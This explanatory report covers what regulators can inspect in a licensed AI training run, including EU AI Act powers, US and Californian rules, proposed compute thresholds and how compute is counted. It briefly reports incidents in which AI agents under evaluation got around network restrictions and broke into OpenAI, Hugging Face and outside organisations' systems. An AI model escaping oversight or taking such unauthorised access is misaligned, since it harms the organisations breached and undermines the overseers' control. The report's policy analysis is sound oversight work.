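# What Regulators Can Inspect Inside a Licensed AI Training Run

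## What a training run is and what a licence would ask about it

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. It produces a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model behaves, such as which word a chatbot writes next or which command a software agent issues. The weights start out random. The training program has the model make a prediction, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this process for months on thousands of specialised chips.

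Few companies can afford the largest runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that regulators would need to watch five to ten. Several groups have proposed requiring these developers to get a government licence before they start such a run. The licence would achieve little if nobody could check that the developer complied with it. The checks that are possible depend on what evidence a run leaves and who holds it.

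The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it takes. Belfield gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using the FLOP count as a trigger for regulation because it correlates with capability and risk, a regulator can get it early, and outsiders can verify it. A model's capabilities would be a more direct trigger, but Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

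### The stages and their traces

The developer first gathers data, including text, code, images and material generated by other models, then filters it, removes duplicates and splits it into the small units that a model reads. The developer holds nearly all the resulting files, filtering scripts and download logs. A publisher that sold an archive has a contract, and a website may have a log of the developer's software collecting its pages, but neither record shows which data was finally used to train the model.

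Pretraining comes next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as the first optimisation of a model on large datasets, before any adaptation to particular tasks. Outsiders can notice a large pretraining run from its electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that ten thousand chips of the H100 class (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. The power supplier has the meter readings, and if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has bookings, bills and network records. Sales records and other documents link chips to buyers. The same paper reports that the research group Epoch AI matched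 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

All of this is evidence that machines were busy, but not of what they computed. A 10-megawatt load that never drops at night could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and a bill for chip-hours doesn't show which program ran. The developer holds the records that do show what the chips computed: the training code, the settings, the order in which the data went in, and the running log of the model's errors.

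During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints so that a crash loses hours of work instead of the whole run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment, often with the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It is also a working model, so anyone with the file, the matching software and enough chips can test it or train it further. Checkpoints may be stored on a cloud company's disks, though encryption can keep that company from reading them. The developer can delete old ones at any time unless a rule forbids it.

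After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This post-training leaves behind task environments, scoring code and transcripts, which the developer also holds. It also makes it hard to say when a run ends, because a developer can take a finished model a year later and train it further. Scher and colleagues therefore treat post-training as a separate run with a lower limit. In broader usage, a training run is the whole sequence, and this sense is more helpful for asking how a particular model was made.

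Before releasing a model, developers test it, let staff use it and run it as an agent inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July, and an outside authority without access to the company's logs would have had less evidence than they did.

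Release is the last stage. The developer opens the model to customers over the internet or publishes the weights for anyone to download, and outsiders in general can examine how it behaves for the first time. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the release decision may be the last of hundreds, including decisions about which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

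### Licence, approval, report

A licence for a training run is permission that an authority gives in advance, and a run without one is unlawful. The licence comes with conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it if the developer breaks them.

A regulator can instead approve the model after training. Belfield calls this a "release gate", where independent testers examine the finished model and the regulator decides whether the developer may deploy it. An American bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, takes this approach. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill's text on Congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy such a system unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe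 models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that also applies to the model, since it would give the government power to block unsafe ones.

A reporting duty is lighter still, because the developer must report to the government but need not wait for an answer. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies powers to verify their claims.

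The three can develop from one another. Belfield sketches a path on which developers first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they begin, as rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments already do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the wider term "approval regulation" for regimes that approve a product's development, production and marketing, and takes American aviation, drug and nuclear regulation as its models.

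An inspector who approves a finished model can test the model itself, but one who enforces a licence has to establish facts about the training process, and once the run is over only the records of that process remain. A figure in a licence application may also decide whether a very expensive run goes ahead, so the developer has more reason to skew it than if it were in a report that only informs the government.

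### What the proposals ask for

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant for a coalition of states under American and Chinese leadership, and its purpose is to hold AI development back. Still, its article on training spells out in unusual detail what permission for a run could involve:

- Before the run starts, the authority receives all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Its staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. If they do not get enough access, the authority may refuse the run.
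- Inspectors for the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must each approve in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
- The authority agrees beforehand to a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each one when it makes it.
- On request the developer hands over checkpoints, including the final model. If monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the authority can order a pause.

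The draft's article on training does not list any forbidden datasets. But an authority could keep out certain material, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, by reviewing the data and refusing approval.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to present risk plans that include a procedure for shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies above a certain computing speed would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if they added no significant capability. A developer that crossed certain lines, such as letting AI systems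 improve other AI systems, could lose its licences, have its models deleted and be prosecuted.

Belfield adds two conditions on how the run is conducted: independent testing at intervals throughout training, and security against theft of the weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of this security. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 reached even the third, at which a developer could probably fend off criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

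The compute limits are the easiest conditions to compare, and Koopmanschap and Barten have compared them across eight proposals. Four of the proposals include approval by an authority before training, and four set numerical thresholds. Those with thresholds include the draft treaty; *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's 2025 book-length essay against building superintelligence.

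| Proposal | Regulated from | Banned above | Computing speed regulated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The proposed thresholds differ widely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new run of that size would be illegal under their draft but would not need a licence under *A Narrow Path*. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose low numbers because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute every year.

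"Regulated" also has different meanings across the proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre as licensing, and the 10²² FLOP threshold in the draft treaty as monitoring. But the draft treaty requires written approval before a "monitored" run can begin, which is effectively a licence. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Aguirre's compute-accounting provision requires only calculating and reporting the total. Aguirre does discuss permission elsewhere, in the form of chips that allow a metered amount of training and then stop until someone renews the authorisation. The proposals also count different operations. The definition in the web edition of *Keep the Future Human* includes data preparation and other computation that fed into the model, so a run could reach 10²⁵ FLOP by Aguirre's count but not by a narrower one.

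No major jurisdiction openly licenses training runs, although the American government reviews some models before release and the European Union has powers over developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would come closer. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Press accounts differ on what would follow the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes federal approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes something closer to a permit to do any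 advanced AI work, with full government access to a company's data centres and digital systems. The bill has not become law, and Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support it.

### How good is the evidence?

Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that there are 30 centimetres of insulation in the roof. The fact is declared if the builder's word is the only support for it. It is corroborated if someone else's record supports it, such as a supplier's delivery note showing enough material for 30 centimetres. It is observed if a surveyor lifts a board and measures the insulation. A corroborated fact may still be wrong, because the material may have gone into another roof, and an observation covers only the places where the surveyor measured.

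Facts about a training run fall into the same grades. A compute figure is declared when the developer writes in its application that a run will take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and afterwards that it did. The figure is corroborated when the cloud company's records show a matching number of chip-hours. It is observed when the authority takes its own readings from the chips, or repeats part of the run and gets the same result.

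A second record can corroborate the first only if it comes from a different company, which is less common than one might expect. Google designs AI chips and runs its own data centres. When it trains a model there, it keeps both the cloud provider's records and the developer's, so an authority that wants a second source has to go to the electricity supplier or the factory that made the chips.

Proposals for inspection often focus on four properties of a run: its compute, training data, evaluation results and checkpoints. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and allocation of compute, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations among the things that could be verified today or in the near future. It describes predicting a model's behaviour from its internals as much less feasible, because the techniques are not reliable enough.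 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) classes even the verification of training data, computing workloads and audits as unsolved problems.

Checkpoints get less attention in these lists than in the draft treaty, where they make a pause order usable. An authority can test a checkpoint from halfway through a run in time to stop the run, whereas test results on the final model arrive after training has ended.

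## What authorities can legally demand today

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has imposed duties since August 2025 on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. For the first year, the European Commission could only engage with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026, it can compel them to produce documents and open their models to testing, and it can restrict what they sell. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, which is not a separate legal body.

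The Act does not require a licence for training. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it doesn't need permission to continue. But an authority that enforced a licence would want much of the same evidence as the Commission, so the wording of the European powers is a good guide to what it would and wouldn't get.

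### Documents

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to draw up, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also ask it to send a request. The developer remains responsible for any answers its lawyers give.

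*Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents of the documentation. Every developer of a general-purpose model must describe:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (the weights, roughly speaking);
- the training process, with the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, cleaned and filtered it, and how many data points there were;
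- the computing resources, for example in FLOP, and the training time;
- the energy consumption, known or estimated.

The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation methods and results, and describe any adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

This information covers much of what an inspector would ask about compute, data and evaluations, but the developer writes all of it, so every figure is self-reported. The energy figure often cannot serve as an independent check on the compute figure, because a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may calculate it from the compute.

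The annex does not mention the order of the training data, the running log of errors or the checkpoints. The Commission could try to get these as "additional information" under Article 91, which has no closed list. But it would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance with the Act, which does not limit the size of a run. A licensing authority that had such a limit to enforce could justify the request more easily.

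Article 91 also applies only to the developer, a gap that matters more for verification. The Commission can't use it to obtain records of chip-hours from a cloud company or meter readings from an electricity supplier, which would corroborate the developer's figures.

### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may then request access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or other technical means, including source code.

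The article is short on detail, and the Commission supplied the detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the tools, components and conditions. It may also set a minimum speed and throughput, so that a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The access may include:

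- the API and "internal access";
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it.

Under the regulation, access may also include, but is not limited to, every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This is the part of the European system that lets an authority examine a model directly instead of reading about it. An evaluator who has the weights can count the parameters and run any test, but can't tell from them how many operations the training took.

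The Commission may also have the developer disable logging that would record its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions from the logs and train its next version to pass them. But a log of inspectors' access, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also protects the developer against careless or dishonest inspectors. With logging off, a developer that disputes a result has no record of its own. Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer access to the Commission's file only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings, and that access excludes the Commission's internal documents.

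### Does "access to a model" include the training run?

Every item on the regulation's list concerns a model that already exists and can run. The list covers infrastructure "used for hosting" the model, which most naturally means the servers that run it for users and testers. It does not name the training cluster, the training data or the intermediate checkpoints. It names source code but does not specify whether that includes the training code.

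The Commission could argue for a wider reading. The list is not exhaustive, and the engineers who train a model have access to its checkpoints, error logs and data stores, so employee-level access would cover those too. The regulation also requires the developer to give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. An earlier checkpoint would arguably be such an element if evaluators wanted to know when in training a dangerous ability appeared.

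A developer would reply that an implementing regulation can only fill in the law above it, and that Article 92 concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The developer could argue that a checkpoint saved in March is not the model released in June, because its weights are different. The developer could also cite the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which *Annex XI* relies on. The definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a model still in training seems to fit that description. The duty to notify the Commission during development weighs against this reading, since that duty would make little sense if the Act ignored a model until its release.

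The wider reading looks most plausible for old checkpoints of a model already on sale, and least plausible for a run in progress. The Commission could probably request training data and logs more easily as information under Article 91 than as "access". Even if it established a right to access checkpoints, there might be none to inspect, because neither the articles on its powers nor the regulation requires a developer to keep them.

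Under one clause of the regulation, when a developer shares information in real time or nearly so, the Commission defines the method and duration. This clause could one day cover a feed of readings from a training cluster. But it appears among the rules on how to transmit documents, such as those on electronic signatures and registered mail, and does not itself require anyone to set up a feed.

### Orders and fines

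The Commission can then request measures under Article 93. It can ask a developer to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the developer to mitigate that risk. If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

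The measures in Article 93 are suited to a product on the market. They don't include a power to pause a training run, as the draft treaty does. Perhaps the Commission could request a pause as mitigation, but it would have to complete an evaluation first, and a run can finish in a few months.

Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market. As before, the list of measures is not exhaustive and does not mention training.

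Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access, but this appears to be a mix-up. Article 101 of the Act sets a single ceiling for all of these offences, and the lower figures come from Article 99(5), which covers false information given to other authorities. If the fine for refusing access were lower, a developer could gain by refusing an inspection that would reveal a more heavily fined offence.

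A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A developer can delete checkpoints and logs long before the period for imposing a fine ends.

### On-site inspections

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, lists on-site inspections among the Office's new investigatory powers, alongside fines and periodic penalty payments. The power set out in the law's text is much narrower than a right for European officials to enter a data centre and look at a training run.

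The inspection power in *Article 75a* covers only AI systems. It applies when the AI Office carries out its tasks under Article 75(1), which concern systems rather than models. In the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The sentence that creates the power refers to tasks "under this Section", meaning the Act's section on enforcement, and the rules on supervising model developers are in a separate section. Christoph explains that the Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. CADE lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

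Within those limits, officials may enter business premises, examine books and data on any medium, take copies, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, a power that is missing for checkpoints under the model rules.

But the premises must be "located in the Union", and the leading American developers train their largest models mostly in the United States. The article also allows remote inspections, and it may help indirectly with models because the Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act. A document about training found while inspecting a chatbot could presumably support a case about the model behind it, though nobody seems to have tried this yet.

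### The first requests

The Commission treats informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, according to its enforcement page. But on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their special duties. Under *Article 75a*, a company may decline a "simple request". Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and obliges the developer to answer.

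Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of recipients in the dozens. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, by the certification company Nemko, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Apart from copyright, which touches on the training data, none of these subjects concerns how a training run was carried out.

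In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried the same news from a Swiss agency three days later.

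Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) retells at length. The Euronews article ties the requests to two incidents, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether the companies received new letters or only the August ones, since the subjects Virkkunen named in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) match the earlier list.

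Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all, because the models were escaping from tests. Their doubt is consistent with the Act's exemption for models still in development and not yet on the market. If the exemption covers a model advanced enough to break into another company's computers, it very likely also covers one still in pretraining. How the Commission handles the two cases will therefore matter for training runs as well. As of early December 2026, no fine, compulsory evaluation or recall appears to have followed.

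The Commission can also find cases through reports from others. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on someone else's model can report a breach. The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. An employee who worked on a run may well be the only person outside management who knows that the documentation is wrong.

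### Who would do the inspecting

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally chooses them through an open call, and may keep a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement. Under Regulation 2026/1755, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, whether the expert had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Experts declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment.

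The Commission has to take these ties into account, but none of them leads to automatic exclusion. A strict ban might have left it with almost no evaluators, since the firms with the most experience testing frontier models gained much of that experience by working for the developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own staff.

That staff is small. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 40 safety staff are the closer match for that figure, since all 160 would supervise models, so the Office would need about four times as many. The Omnibus has meanwhile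 given the Office chatbots and platform systems to supervise too.

### The United States

Congress has passed no law on inspecting AI training. The federal government acts through an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and through older export laws.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at these operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government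 then choose those partners together.

The threshold is a capability, so the size of a training run alone does not determine whether a developer crosses it. The order covers access to models and contains nothing on training data, compute or checkpoints. Some developers have voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department, but these do not turn the order into an inspection power. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

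Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to take the models off the market until July. The Center for American Progress describes the events that followed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

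The think tank concludes that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. Adam Conner, who wrote the analysis, made the case again in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

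Others had read the order differently when it came out:

- CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* saw a timid document. The director of the National Economic Council, Kevin Hassett, had floated a system like the approval of new medicines, and the technology industry and parts of the White House had resisted.
- The free-market think tank CEI, in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, welcomed the rejection of formal licensing but worried about the government's role in picking out frontier models and trusted partners.
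- NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* found that the order closes the door on an "FDA for AI" and yet builds the scaffolding for one, because a mandatory system would need just such a government benchmark.
- One commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* expected the same outcome and objected to it. The comment noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, and called it "egregious" to classify how the system would work.

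Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have set up compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt because the order invokes none. That is a good argument about formal licensing, but it doesn't fully answer Conner's point. A request that a company agreed to because it saw what happened to a competitor is harder to challenge in court than a permit requirement.

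No public rule makes it unlawful to release an American model without approval, so this is not strictly a licence. OpenAI still waited for approval before the broad launch of GPT-5.6. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for that episode, although two companies in one summer are weak evidence of a system, and the text that might settle the question is secret. Such a licence would cover only the release of a model. None of the reported steps gave officials access to a training cluster or its records, and a developer could complete a run of any size before the government asked about it.

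### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe it as filling a void left by Congress, with a focus on transparency. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send that office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

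The duty about internal use is unusual because it can cover a model that the developer has not released. But the summaries are declared evidence, like the EU documentation, and the state has no equivalent of Article 92 that would let it test the model for itself.

To check what AI companies are doing, California currently depends on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, on incident reports, and on lawsuits in which the Attorney General could demand documents. A November 2026 report on the law by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions calls its approach "trust but verify". The verification part is less developed than the trust part. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters, such as which companies the policies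 should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be, as choices still to make.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can satisfy SB 53 by disclosing a weak policy and following it. ARI prefers the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, which included a duty to have reasonable safeguards and not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on California's, according to GovAI and its co-authors. A duty to be "reasonable" would let a court judge a company against more than its own promises, but it would not give inspectors any more access to the training run.

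The table sets out the powers side by side, with the penalty for a developer that does not cooperate.

| Power | Object | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 91 | The developer's documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | A request from the Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | The model: API, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Same |
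| EU, Article 93 | Compliance steps, risk mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessity; for mitigation, a serious concern after an evaluation | Same |
| EU, interim measures under Regulation 2026/1755 | The model's availability on the market, among other things | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None specified in the regulation |
| EU, *Article 75a* | Premises in the EU, records and staff, for certain AI systems | Supervision of those systems | Fines under Article 99(5); police help against obstruction |
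| US, Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier models, up to 30 days before release to partners | The developer volunteers | None |
| US, export controls | Foreign access to a model | A decision by the Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries on internal use | More than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

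## Counting the compute of a declared run

The proposed licences, the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk and California's SB 53 all apply above a set number of operations. An authority enforcing such a threshold needs to know how many FLOP a run took. The developer supplies the first figure, which the authority must check against records the developer didn't write. Before that check, they must agree on which operations to count.

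### What goes into the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, extends this to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) turned this into a working definition in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper.

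By default, the count includes all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of the deployed model. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it changes the final model's weights itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's state at that moment. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore count, while data cleaning, failed experiments and abandoned branches of a run do not.

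AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question matters. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A count limited to weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Such a count would also miss computation in reinforcement learning for language models, because a model has to write its attempts at a task before training can use them.

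It is harder to decide whether to count synthetic data, meaning material that one model generates for training another. The JRC paper leaves it out if other developers could reuse it, arguing that it resembles any other dataset, that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it, and that the compute per example is ill-defined when a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps one. But the paper acknowledges that the recital suggests counting it. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on training compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the things that count. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on generating reusable data and 8 × 10²⁴ on training with it. The run stays under 10²⁵ by the JRC definition but exceeds it by the Commission's.

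The definitions also differ on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the larger model during the smaller one's training, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission does count the larger model's training when it decides whether the small model is a general-purpose one, for which the threshold is 10²³ FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

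The JRC scheme counts the compute of merged models differently depending on how the developer combines them. If the developer averages the weights of several separately trained models, the scheme counts any shared starting model once and adds up everything else. If the developer instead joins the models as "experts" in one larger network, which sends each piece of text to only a few of them, the scheme by default counts only the largest. Ten unrelated models of 10²⁵ FLOP each thus count as 10²⁶ FLOP if averaged, but 10²⁵ if joined as experts. The scheme's authors note that someone could hide compute this way, but they had seen no evidence that anyone did.

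They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute. If a developer left these out of its figure, a declared 10²⁵ operations could mean an actual 1.25 × 10²⁵. That error is tolerable for sorting models into broad classes, but a licence with a fixed ceiling would need to account for the omitted compute.

### When the developer knows

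Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about the size of a run.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum available compute, approximate number of parameters |
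| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings that worked in trial runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total |

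The study recommends that the developer give notice when it commits its resources, because by then it has a reliable estimate of the run's compute but hasn't yet spent most of the money. The study is inconsistent about how early this is. According to its summary, the developer is sufficiently certain of the estimate one to three weeks before training, but decides on resources three to four weeks before.

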